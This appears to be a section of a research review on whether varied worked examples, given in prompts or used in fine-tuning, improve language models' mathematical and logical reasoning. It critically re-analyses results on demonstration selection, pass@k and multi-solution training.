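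### Demonstrations from another domain

If reasoning matters more than topic, demonstrations on another subject should help when their reasoning fits the query. In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) paired demonstrations from one dataset with queries from another, in 25 combinations. They compared three text-based methods of retrieving demonstrations with using no demonstrations.

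The largest gains came on LogicalDeduction, a set of logic puzzles. Gemma 3 27B scored up to 12.3 points higher with demonstrations from ProofWriter, a set of deductive proofs. Smaller models were less reliable. Gemma 3 4B lost 19.7 points on the same puzzles when its demonstrations came from another logic dataset and were chosen for the words they shared with the puzzle.

Le Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to shared reasoning structure, but their results give reason to doubt this. For the 27-billion-parameter model, demonstrations from the three other logic datasets raised the LogicalDeduction score by 8.6 to 10.5 points, averaged over the retrieval methods. Arithmetic demonstrations from GSM8K raised it by 9.0. Grade-school arithmetic has little in common with LogicalDeduction's puzzles, so the demonstrations may mainly have shown the model how to write out its steps. Le Liu and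 colleagues also classified the reasoning in queries that the model got wrong without demonstrations and right with them. But most of the retrieved demonstrations had the same few structures, and the analysis left out queries that stayed wrong, so it can't isolate the effect of matching structures.

*MathNet* offers a more direct test. Its experts paired 35 olympiad problems with others that share a lemma, a reduction or a more general form. One pair consists of a formal equation between products of consecutive integers and a story about two people multiplying long runs of numbers. Seven models tried each problem alone, with a problem chosen by embeddings, and with the expert's choice, each with its solution. Averaged over the models, the accuracies were:

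| Graders | No demonstration | Chosen by embeddings | Chosen by experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 61.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| Language models | 62.2 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

The expert's choice did best with both kinds of grader, beating embeddings by 0.8 points with one and 4.9 with the other. Human graders found it better for only three of the seven models. With 35 problems, a single model's score has a standard error of up to eight points, so the benefit could range from negligible to substantial.

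Even a perfect match can make no difference if the model hardly needs help. Rashid and Kellis gave DeepSeek-v4-flash a solved, equivalent problem for each of 210 competition problems. Compared with no demonstration, this corrected 10 wrong answers but made 13 correct ones wrong, while a deliberately misleading problem corrected 8 and made 11 wrong. Almost every answer that the model finished within its length limit was already correct.

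### When the guess is wrong

All these selection methods have to predict the query's reasoning from the question alone. If the question asks for the minimum of |x − 1| + |x − 2| + |x − 4|, a model might reasonably predict that the solution involves setting the derivative to zero. Matching would then fill the prompt with solutions that use this method, which fails here.

Such guesses can be poor. Rashid and Kellis asked three language models which of ten candidate problems, some of them decoys, needs the same technique as a heavily disguised query. When embeddings from Google's Gemini had put the right problem among the ten, the models picked it 44%, 11% and 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

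Many other problems can be solved by more than one method. *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, instructs its language-model judge to accept a match with any natural approach, and gives the example of an inequality that might be proved with either of two standard inequalities or with calculus. A wrong guess about the method does the most harm when several methods look plausible but only one works.

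A small calculation shows the trade-off, with invented numbers. Suppose three strategies look plausible and exactly one works. The model answers 80% of queries correctly if all its demonstrations use the working strategy, 75% if they are split between that strategy and one other, and 69% if they are split among all three. If the working strategy is missing, it answers 50% correctly. When the chances that each strategy is the right one are 50%, 30% and 20%, showing only the likeliest gives

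0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65%,

and showing the two likeliest gives

0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70%.

The last column repeats the calculation for a more confident guess:

| Strategies in the prompt | Chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | Chances of 90%, 7% and 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likeliest only | 65% | 77% |
| Two likeliest | 70% | 74% |
| All three | 69% | 69% |

Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right when the demonstrations match the strategy a problem needs, 50% when they show the wrong strategy, and 69% when they show all three. Guessing the strategy and showing only that one is then better than showing all three if the guess is right more than about 63% of the time. If accuracy with the wrong strategy falls to 40%, the guess has to be right about 73% of the time. When the guess is uncertain, showing two strategies can work better than showing either one or all three.

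The result depends on how much accuracy the model loses when several strategies share the prompt, which none of these studies measured. The closest evidence comes from An and colleagues, although their diverse sets varied the questions rather than the strategies. They also tested a version of the Spider questions with altered wording, which should make the skill harder to guess. The model that had scored 77.1 with skill descriptions and 74.6 with maximal marginal relevance scored 60.5 and 60.7 on this version. Choosing demonstrations by the correct answer raised its score to 65.5, so a better guess of the skill could still have helped. For the other three models tested on both versions, the lead of skill descriptions over diverse selection shrank but didn't disappear.

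## Do examples in the prompt still help models trained to reason?

A few worked solutions in the prompt usually make a reasoning model less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from demonstrations that resemble the query, so it doesn't show that varied ones would reduce accuracy too. Results with dozens of short demonstrations are more encouraging, but variety in the reasoning seems to explain only part of them. Giving each strategy its own prompt and combining the answers raises accuracy, although the main experiments used models not trained to reason.

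### Examples that only fix the format

Strong models may gain little from demonstrations even without training to reason at length. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that part of the apparent benefit on GSM8K came from a scoring error. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a response as the answer, which can be the wrong number when the model has boxed its answer as instructed. Demonstrations led the models to finish with a phrase like "So the answer is", so the last number was the model's answer. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, the prompt without demonstrations did best.

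They then compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations on GSM8K and MATH. Three of these select for variety among the questions: maximal marginal relevance, a determinantal point process and Vote-k. With the corrected scoring, most models did as well or better without demonstrations. Demonstrations clearly helped only weak or old models, such as Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. The last two are also among the models used to produce Pattern-CoT's results.

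Demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional ones, but rarely better than no demonstrations. Replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" hardly affected Qwen2.5-72B's performance. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such models mostly ignore demonstrations. If so, variety among the demonstrations can't matter much.

### Similar examples can do harm

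Reasoning models often do worse with demonstrations, so they evidently don't ignore them. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each query, they found the most similar questions in a collection of 114,000 problems and put DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for those problems in the prompt. The queries came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

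A single demonstration lowered every model's accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA. Three demonstrations lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4–8% on GPQA. This is surprising, especially for the two models trained on the same kind of text as the demonstrations.

Wang and colleagues diagnose two causes: the model copies steps from a problem that only looks the same, or it fails to transfer the demonstrated strategy. In one case, the task is to count the sets of chairs that eight people can occupy in a row of 16 if nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The demonstration turns a rule about neighbours into a list of forbidden pairs. The useful strategy is to list what the rule forbids, which in this task is three occupied chairs in a row. But the model applied the demonstration's rule and let no two people sit next to each other. That rule allows only 9 sets of chairs, instead of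 the correct 2,907. Wang and colleagues class this as a failure to transfer the strategy, though one could equally call it copying.

Wang and colleagues' main example of copying is less convincing. The query is about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The demonstration splits the same digits into two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, which Wang and colleagues treat as a misapplied step from the demonstration.

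But the conclusion is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference is even and must be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, which is impossible because the four smallest digits add up to 10. The difference must therefore be 0. The model may still have made a mistake elsewhere in this problem.

Some of the loss with three demonstrations may also come from lack of room. The retrieved reasoning averaged about 6,100 tokens on AIME, plus 750 for the written answer, so three demonstrations take up roughly 20,700 tokens. Wang and colleagues report a limit of 32,000 tokens for the whole context, which would leave about 11,000 for the model's own reasoning, and hard AIME problems can need more than that.

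We can't tell from this experiment whether varied demonstrations would also do harm, because Wang and colleagues chose all their demonstrations for similarity and didn't compare them with random or varied ones. Varied demonstrations might do less harm if the main problem is copying, but they would do just as much if it is length. If the model can't transfer even one strategy, showing it four is unlikely to help.

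### Extracting the strategy first

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Insight-to-Solve, which uses one demonstration per query:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the query, without solving the query.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution and notes the techniques that should carry over.
3. It solves the query with these notes, but without the demonstration's solution.

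In a longer version, the model then checks and revises its reasoning up to three times. These are the results on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs, next to majority votes among independent solutions written without demonstrations:

| Model | One solution, no demonstration | Vote among 3 | Extracted strategy | Vote among 32 | Extracted strategy, then revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
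| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

Extracting a strategy beats answering once by four to six points, but it also uses the model several times. Wang and colleagues therefore compared their method with votes among 3 and 32 answers, which roughly match how many times each version of the method processes the query. Against the vote among three, the lead shrinks to between 1.3 and 2.7 points, or two to four correct answers in 150 attempts. On GPQA, it is at most 0.2 points. On AIME, the vote among 32 does slightly better than the version with revision. Most of the gain seems to come from extra computation, with the demonstration adding little.

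The largest gain was on GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. Its AIME score rose from 34.0 to 48.0, or by about four problems in 30. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points on AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

Short notes take up much less room in the prompt than full reasoning, so they would at least make it practical to show several strategies at once, though Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

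### Inserting an example when the model hesitates

Another remedy is to give the model a demonstration only when it seems confused. In *Process In-Context Learning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interrupt a reasoning model when it writes a word like "wait" or "maybe" and ask whether it is confused. If it says yes, they ask it to summarise the problem. A program finds demonstrations whose text resembles the query, reranks them using the summary, and inserts the best one into the unfinished reasoning.

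In their example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. Without the insertion, the model applied the 150% to the $130,000 total instead of the purchase price, and got a profit of $65,000 instead of the correct $70,000. With the insertion, which came just after the model had added up the costs, the model reached the right answer.

Gao and colleagues tested two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with at most one demonstration per query. These are averages over GSM8K, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and two smaller sets of competition problems:

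| Use of demonstrations | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.7 | 67.8 |
| Random, before the query | 76.6 | 62.2 |
| Most similar, before the query | 73.3 | 66.8 |
| Relevant, inserted without checking for confusion | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random, inserted after confusion | 77.8 | 67.8 |
| Relevant, inserted after confusion | 83.0 | 72.7 |

Gao and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing a demonstration to put before the query. Across the two models, 15 of the 16 results were lower than the score without demonstrations. The exception was the Llama model with LMS3, a method that can omit the demonstration.

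The results for random demonstrations suggest that similarity isn't the only source of harm. A random demonstration lowered the Llama model's average score by 5.6 points, while a similar one lowered it by 1.0. With the Qwen model, the similar demonstration did more harm. These averages depend heavily on the small datasets, and solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.8 points, so the difference between the models may not mean much. Each prompt contained only one demonstration, so these results can't show whether variety within a set helps.

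Insertion worked only with a relevant demonstration. With a random one inserted at the same moments, both models' accuracy was almost the same as with no demonstration. Allowing three or four interruptions, or inserting three or four demonstrations at once, usually lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra demonstrations introduce competing patterns, which would be a reason not to mix strategies, but the extra demonstrations may just interrupt the reasoning. In either case, the method matches demonstrations to the step where the model is stuck as well as to the question.

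### Many short examples

A prompt can hold far more than three demonstrations if their solutions are short. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* reports tests with up to 128, using the short solutions that come with each dataset. As the number of demonstrations grew, models not trained to reason, including Llama-3.3-70B, often got worse at mathematics, while reasoning models tended to improve. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128, and its reasoning per query was 24% shorter with 128.

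Qwen3-14B's whole gain came from the last doubling, from 64 to 128 demonstrations. It had scored 65.8% with 32 and 65.1% with 64. GPT-5.2 stayed between 74% and 76% on the same problems. On questions about detective stories, Qwen3-14B fell from 76.0% to 72.7%. A rise between 16 and 128 demonstrations also doesn't show that 128 are better than none.

The same study comes closest to testing varied sets on reasoning models. For each query, a program chose either the most similar or the least similar training questions as demonstrations, and the researchers compared both with an unselected set. Similar demonstrations consistently worked worse than dissimilar ones on geometry, number theory and detective stories, for both reasoning and ordinary models. They worked better on a task that only required sorting banking requests into categories.

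A retrieved demonstration can resemble the query but use a method that doesn't solve it. In one geometry query, a right triangle has legs of 60 and 80, and a perpendicular from the right angle divides the hypotenuse into two pieces. The question asks for the length of the longer piece, which similar triangles give as 80 × 80/100 = 64. The retrieved demonstration also involves connected right triangles, but those triangles have 60° angles, so its solution repeatedly halves lengths.

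This is better evidence for avoiding demonstrations similar to the query than for seeking variety. Demonstrations that are all unlike the query can still be like each other, for example if they all come from one distant topic. The unselected set was probably more varied than the similar one, but the researchers didn't measure that.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on varied reasoning. They kept every question and answer in the geometry prompt but replaced all the solutions with the solution to the first question. The demonstrations then had no variety in their reasoning, and almost none of it fitted its question:

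| Model | Solutions in the prompt | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | the right one for each question | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | the same one throughout | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | the right one for each question | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | the same one throughout | 67.0 | 70.6 |

When 127 of the 128 demonstrated solutions belonged to another question, Qwen3-8B kept 8.1 points of its 9.4-point gain, and Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain. The researchers conclude from these drops that the models learn procedures from the demonstrations, but the drops amount to only 6 of the 479 test problems for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Qwen3-14B. Varied reasoning can hardly be the main reason more demonstrations helped Qwen3-8B.

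The order of the demonstrations also matters, and on reasoning tasks it matters more as their number grows. The researchers treat each demonstration's embedding as a point and connect the points in order to form a path. The angle by which the path turns at each point measures how abruptly the content changes. Across random orders of the same demonstrations, accuracy tended to be lower when the angles were larger (a correlation of −0.55).

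In all 16 comparisons, the smooth order scored higher than an order that also kept related demonstrations close together but made sharp turns, by between 0.2 and 7.7 points. The results against the original order were less consistent. Smoothing raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 demonstrations, but it slightly lowered Qwen3-14B's number theory score at three of the four prompt lengths.

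The order of the examples complicates any test of variety. A varied set in random order probably changes more abruptly from one example to the next than a uniform set does, so it could perform worse because of its order even if its content is better.

The source of the solutions can have a similar effect. With 16 number-theory demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% using solutions by the larger Qwen3-14B and 83.6% using its own. With 128 demonstrations, it scored only 81.2% using the larger model's solutions and 88.5% using its own. Varied strategies collected from a stronger model may therefore be harder for a smaller model to use, at least in long prompts.

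### One strategy per prompt

Putting each strategy in a separate prompt avoids the problem of order, and the model doesn't have to choose between strategies. Wu and colleagues have a model list possible strategies for a problem without solving it. They add each strategy to its own copy of the problem and draw the same number of solutions for each. They then discard the strategies whose solutions disagree most about the answer, since disagreement suggests that the model can't carry out the strategy reliably, and take a majority vote among the remaining solutions.

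Their theory explains when this should help. Suppose three strategies succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time on some problem, and the model uses one of them for 70% of its solutions and each of the others for 15%. If the most common strategy is also the most reliable, 66.5% of the solutions will be correct. If it is the least reliable, only 33.5% will be. Using all three equally often gives 50% in both cases. Even sampling therefore improves accuracy when the model relies mostly on a poor strategy, but reduces it when the model relies mostly on a good one. Discarding unreliable strategies is meant to recover some of that loss.

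The model can list strategies with or without demonstrations of how to list them. Another version finds strategies by looking for steps that several trial solutions share. These are the accuracies of majority votes among 32 solutions:

| Model | Problems | Ordinary sampling | Listed, no demonstrations | Listed, with demonstrations | Shared steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
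| GPT-4o-mini | AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AIME 2025 | 56.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 66.6 |

Every version beat ordinary sampling, by two to six problems out of 30. No single difference is very reliable, but all are in the same direction, and Lee and colleagues also found gains from spreading solutions over several approaches. On AQuA, where ordinary sampling already scored about 89%, the gains were at most 2.7 points.

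Most of the gain came from sampling evenly across strategies. Discarding unreliable strategies raised GPT-4o-mini's score on AIME 2025 from 20.0 to 23.3 at best, a difference of one problem. The benefit also doesn't depend on solving problems the model couldn't solve before. On AIME 2024, GPT-4.1-mini's pass@32 was no higher than with ordinary sampling, but the correct answer won the vote more often.

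*Dipper* (Lau, Hu and colleagues, 2024) varies the instructions instead. Its seven basic instructions include "Answer this question as a scientist would" and one that tells the model to rephrase the question before answering. Qwen2-MATH-1.5B scored 57.31% on MATH when it solved each problem once with each instruction and the final answer was chosen by vote. It scored 55.76% with seven solutions from the same plain prompt, and 56.55% on average when all seven solutions used the same instruction.

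For larger experiments, GPT-4o wrote 200 instructions, and a program chose a set by maximising

log det(RRᵀ) + α × (sum of the instructions' accuracies).

Each row of R is the embedding of one instruction, scaled to length 1. For two instructions with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so it is 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 at 0.5. α sets how much accuracy counts relative to diversity. With nine instructions chosen this way, the vote scored nearly ten points higher than a single solution. With three, the small model's vote scored slightly higher than a single solution from the 7-billion-parameter version.

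A longer version of *Dipper* reports that the program estimated each instruction's accuracy from only 20 questions. The standard error is therefore about 11 points, and the true accuracies of most of the instructions probably differ by less than that. The prompts for MATH also all contained the same four worked examples, so the experiment varied the instructions but not the demonstrations. Nobody classified the solutions, so we don't know whether a model that answers "as a scientist would" uses a different strategy or only different phrasing.

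The method for combining answers may matter more than the method for varying prompts. With five randomly chosen instructions, a majority vote scored 56.63%, while a language model that read all five solutions and wrote a final answer scored 64.87%. Part of that gain may come from that model's own ability to solve the problem.

None of these experiments put all the strategies into one prompt for comparison. A direct test would compare prompts that each show one strategy with prompts that show all of them, drawing the same number of solutions in each condition. Separate prompts would probably do better in a vote because they ensure that each strategy gets a share of the solutions. With a mixed prompt, the model could still use the same strategy nearly every time.

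That advantage may be smaller for reasoning models. Wu and colleagues found that, on AIME problems, GPT-4o-mini's choice of strategies was about 50% further from an even split than that of the stronger GPT-4.1-mini. A reasoning model can also try one method, reject it and start another within a single response, so it may need less outside help to use more than one method.

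## Does fine-tuning on several solutions per problem help?

Fine-tuning a model on several solutions to each problem, instead of one, usually makes it more likely to find a correct answer when it has ten or more attempts. The effect on accuracy with a single attempt is smaller and less consistent. A dataset that mixes methods but shows only one per problem can teach a model to commit to one method for each question. Few of the experiments tested whether their solutions used different strategies.

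### Three solutions per problem or three times as many problems

Ju and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 300 long solutions. One training set had 300 random problems with one solution each. The other had 100 problems with three solutions each, and they used RPD, their step-by-step measure of distance, to select both the problems and the solutions. They also built other three-solution sets for comparison. The tests were AIME 2024, the hardest problems in MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems. These are averages over the three:

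| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.3 | 56.2 |
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 35.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 32.8 | 59.3 |
| 100 × 3, selected by embeddings of whole solutions | 34.2 | 59.3 |
| 100 × 3, selected by embeddings of summaries | 34.4 | 57.8 |
| 100 × 3, selected by a language model | 33.4 | 58.5 |
| 100 × 3, selected by RPD | 36.2 | 61.1 |

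The RPD set beat the one-solution set by 2.8 points on pass@16 but by only 0.9 on pass@1. The largest gain in pass@16 was 5.0 points on AIME, which is six more problems solved across four runs of 30 problems each.

### Why pass@1 and pass@16 can disagree

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is this chance averaged over all problems. Suppose a test has ten problems. Model A solves each of the first six 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Model B solves each of the first six 70% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time.

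| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 92.6% |

Model A is better with one attempt and worse with two or more. Pass@1 is the average success rate across problems, while pass@16 depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve at all. A model that sometimes tries an unusual method may lose a little on easy problems and gain a lot on hard ones.

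In practice, p is unknown, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For example, if two of 16 attempts are correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%.

A high pass@k is most useful when something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt. A majority vote wouldn't help model B much on its four hard problems, because only about one attempt in ten would be correct.

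### Several solutions or different solutions?

Fine-tuning on three random solutions per problem instead of one raised pass@16 by 1.0 point but lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points. Selecting the solutions with RPD raised pass@16 by another 1.8 points, while selecting them by embeddings added nothing. So a little over a third of the total 2.8-point gain in pass@16 came from using several solutions, even without selecting them for variety.

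With the older Qwen2.5-3B, random solutions provided 1.4 points of the 2.8-point gain. They also raised pass@1 from 17.5 to 20.2, more than the RPD set did. The effect on pass@1 therefore varies even within one study.

RPD selected both problems and solutions, and Ju and colleagues tested these two steps separately on the MATH problems. Pass@16 was 77.2 when both were chosen at random. Selecting only the solutions raised it to 77.4, selecting only the problems raised it to 78.4, and selecting both raised it to 79.3. This pattern makes sense because most problems in the collection had only one strategy among their solutions, so choosing among those solutions couldn't add variety.

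But problems with several methods may also be better for training for other reasons, such as their topic or difficulty. Ruling this out would require training a model on one solution to each of 300 problems selected by RPD. Ju and colleagues compared their method only with 300 random problems.

The evidence that the model learned to use more strategies is also weak. The average RPD between its correct solutions was about 4% higher than after training on one solution per problem for problems of medium difficulty, but about 5% lower for easier ones.

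More solutions per problem didn't keep helping. With the total fixed at 300 solutions, so that more per problem meant fewer problems, pass@16 on the MATH problems was 78.0 with two per problem, 79.3 with three, 79.1 with four and 78.5 with five. Ju and colleagues also fine-tuned on all 16 available solutions to each of 225 problems, with about the same number of training updates. Average pass@16 was 58.3, the same as with one solution per problem, and pass@1 was no better than without fine-tuning.

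The gain also appeared at a larger scale. With 3,000 solutions in total, fine-tuning on three solutions for each of 1,000 problems scored 2.6 points higher on pass@16 and 0.6 points higher on pass@1 than fine-tuning on one solution for each of 3,000 problems. However, the filtered collection held only about 1,600 problems, so some of the 3,000 problems must have come from outside it and may have differed in quality.

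### When fifty solutions are enough

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, found almost no effect in a similar comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 50 long, correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, divided among different numbers of problems. The test was a set of 256 competition problems:

| Training data | Pass@1 | Majority vote among 64 |
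| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 problems, five solutions each | 21.19 | 33.20 |
| 25 problems, two solutions each | 20.87 | 33.59 |
| 50 problems, one solution each | 19.29 | 33.59 |

The three votes differ by one problem. Du and colleagues conclude that the number of different problems hardly matters when the total number of solutions is fixed.

This doesn't contradict the RPD experiment, in which several solutions per problem improved pass@k. Du and colleagues didn't report pass@k, and their pass@1 results slightly favour more solutions per problem. They also didn't check whether a problem's solutions used different strategies. All the solutions came from one model run with different random seeds, so many of the sets of five may have repeated one method in different words.

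Training on only 50 solutions seems to have taught the model to reason at length and check its work often, rather than to use particular methods. When Du and colleagues used 50 solutions with wrong final answers, the model scored 21.21% on pass@1 and 33.59% by majority vote, no worse than with correct ones. If the model didn't need correct solutions, it probably didn't learn much from differences in strategy either.

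In the same study, fine-tuning on 20 solutions gave a pass@1 of 17.1%, while putting the same 20 in the prompt gave 5.4%. Results about variety in fine-tuning data may therefore not hold for prompts, and vice versa.

Fine-tuning on fifty solutions written by people worked badly, with pass@1 between 3.9% and 5.5% over four rounds of revision. Du and colleagues suspect that the many writers' inconsistent styles made it harder for the model to learn a stable pattern. If so, variety in style can do harm even when variety in strategy helps. But the human solutions also differed from QwQ's in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

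### Keeping the problems fixed

Li and colleagues used the same problems in both of their training sets and varied only the solutions, which avoids the doubt about problem selection. Several large models wrote at least ten correct solutions to each problem. One training set contained the subset of solutions that differed most from one another, and the other contained the subset that differed least. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on each set. These are the average gains from the more varied set, in percentage points:

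| Task | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths through a grid (Maze) | −0.2 | 8.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| All three | 0.7 | 6.2 |

Pass@10 rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons and pass@1 in 8. These results are the best evidence that differences among the solutions matter, but the differences weren't necessarily strategic. In the Maze task, the model moves right or up between two points, avoiding blocked ones, and the researchers measured the difference between solutions by how many edits turn one sequence of moves into another. Two sequences can differ a lot even if the same strategy produced both. A model trained on varied paths will also try more varied paths, which helps if its first attempt hits a blocked point.

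For mathematics and programming, Li and colleagues measured variety by the distances between embeddings, the type of measure that did worst in Lee and colleagues' tests on pairs of solutions. It is therefore unclear whether the varied mathematics solutions used more strategies or differed mainly in wording.

Sampling more randomly can produce part of the same gain. A setting called temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. On Maze, raising it to 1.2 gave the two smallest models at least about three quarters of the pass@10 improvement they had gained from training on varied solutions. On mathematics, it gave one of them a quarter of that improvement and the other nearly two thirds. On programming, it raised pass@10 for both models more than varied training had. But higher temperature lowered pass@1 in all six cases, whereas varied training usually didn't.

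The advantage of training on varied rather than similar solutions grew when Li and colleagues increased the Maze training set from 1,000 to 4,000 solutions.

### Variety within problems and across problems

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) compared two training sets of GSM8K questions, both with 50% prose solutions and 50% Python code solutions. In one set, every question had one solution of each kind, while in the other, half of the questions had a prose solution and the other half had a code solution.

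When each training problem had only one kind of solution, code or prose, pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@k for large k rose at first and then fell sharply. When each problem had both kinds, pass@k stayed nearly stable. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often the models used code on each test question. Models trained on one kind per problem came to use code almost always on some questions and prose almost always on others, while models trained on both kept a more even mix on each question.

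The first models could still produce both kinds of solution, but their solutions to any one question had become less varied, and pass@k depends on that variety. If prose fails on a question and the model always uses prose for it, more attempts won't help.

The usual training objective explains the difference. Let p be the probability that the model starts a code solution to a particular training problem. If the data contain only code solutions to that problem, this choice adds −log p to the loss, and long training pushes p towards 1, where this term is lowest. If the data contain one solution of each kind, the choice adds −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at an even split, so long training pushes p towards 1/2.

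To predict the kind of solution with certainty, the model has to find something in the question that indicates it. Nothing in a question about marbles explains why its solution is in Python, so the model may learn an accidental cue, such as a name or a phrase, and rely on it in new questions. Nguyen and colleagues call the choice between kinds of solution a "fork in the road" because the text so far doesn't contain enough information to determine the next step.

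They studied these forks more closely in a task with variables. One problem asks for x, given that n is 10 and that two chains of variables start from n:

- In the first chain, m is 12 more than n, k is 3 more than m, and h is 4 more than k.
- In the second chain, l is 19 more than n, j is 17 more than l, and x is 2 more than j.

A solver can reach the answer, 48, by working forwards from n or backwards from x. A solver working forwards can calculate either m or l from n, but only l leads to x. The written solution goes straight to l, with no reason given. A solver working backwards never has to choose, because x depends only on j, j only on l, and l only on n.

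Models trained on backward solutions soon reached nearly perfect scores and kept them. Models trained on forward solutions improved steadily on pass@1, but their pass@k for large k eventually fell. They came to assign very high probability to one choice at the fork, even when it was wrong. This experiment is better controlled than the one with prose and code, because both sets of solutions answer the same problems.

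Nguyen and colleagues partly reversed the loss without more training. For each attempt, they forced two small models to begin with one of the eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. This substantially raised pass@k for large k late in training, and for 8 to 32 attempts it worked better than a higher temperature. The models could apparently still solve the problems in other ways, but they had become very unlikely to begin those solutions.

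Prose and code differ more in format than in strategy, since a program and a paragraph can perform the same steps. But the argument about the loss doesn't depend on how the solutions differ, so it should also apply to different strategies, such as completing the square and taking a derivative. It may also help explain Ju and colleagues' result, since training on three solutions to one problem keeps the model from assigning nearly all its probability to any one of them.

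### A marker for each solution

Fine-tuning on several solutions per problem keeps the model from becoming certain of a single solution, but it doesn't indicate which one the model should write. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) addresses this with set-supervised fine-tuning, which puts a numbered marker before each solution. After training, a user can request different kinds of reasoning by changing the marker.

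The data don't specify which marker belongs to which solution. At each training step, the program calculates how well the model predicts each solution after each marker, and it finds the assignment with the lowest total loss. No two solutions to a problem can share a marker. Suppose there are two solutions and two markers, with these invented losses:

| Solution | After marker 1 | After marker 2 |
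| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Solution A has a loss of 1.0 after marker 1 and 1.2 after marker 2, while solution B has losses of 0.9 and 1.5. Both fit marker 1 better, but the total loss is lower when B gets it (1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1) than when A does (1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5). The program therefore trains the model on B after marker 1 and A after marker 2. This training strengthens the match, so similar solutions tend to get the same marker later.

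Jia and colleagues used six markers and 1,000 problems, each with four solutions from a pool written by versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on two years of AIME, MATH-500, science questions and programming. These are pass@1 scores:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution per problem | 57.8 | 48.8 | 58.1 |
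| Four solutions, ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 | 52.0 | 58.2 |
| Four solutions as a set, random markers | 61.8 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| Four solutions as a set, matched markers | 64.1 | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning of the marker | 64.2 | 58.8 | 63.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on four solutions per problem was barely better than fine-tuning on one, consistent with the small effects on pass@1 in the other studies. Set-supervised fine-tuning on the same data scored 4.1 points higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning on four solutions.

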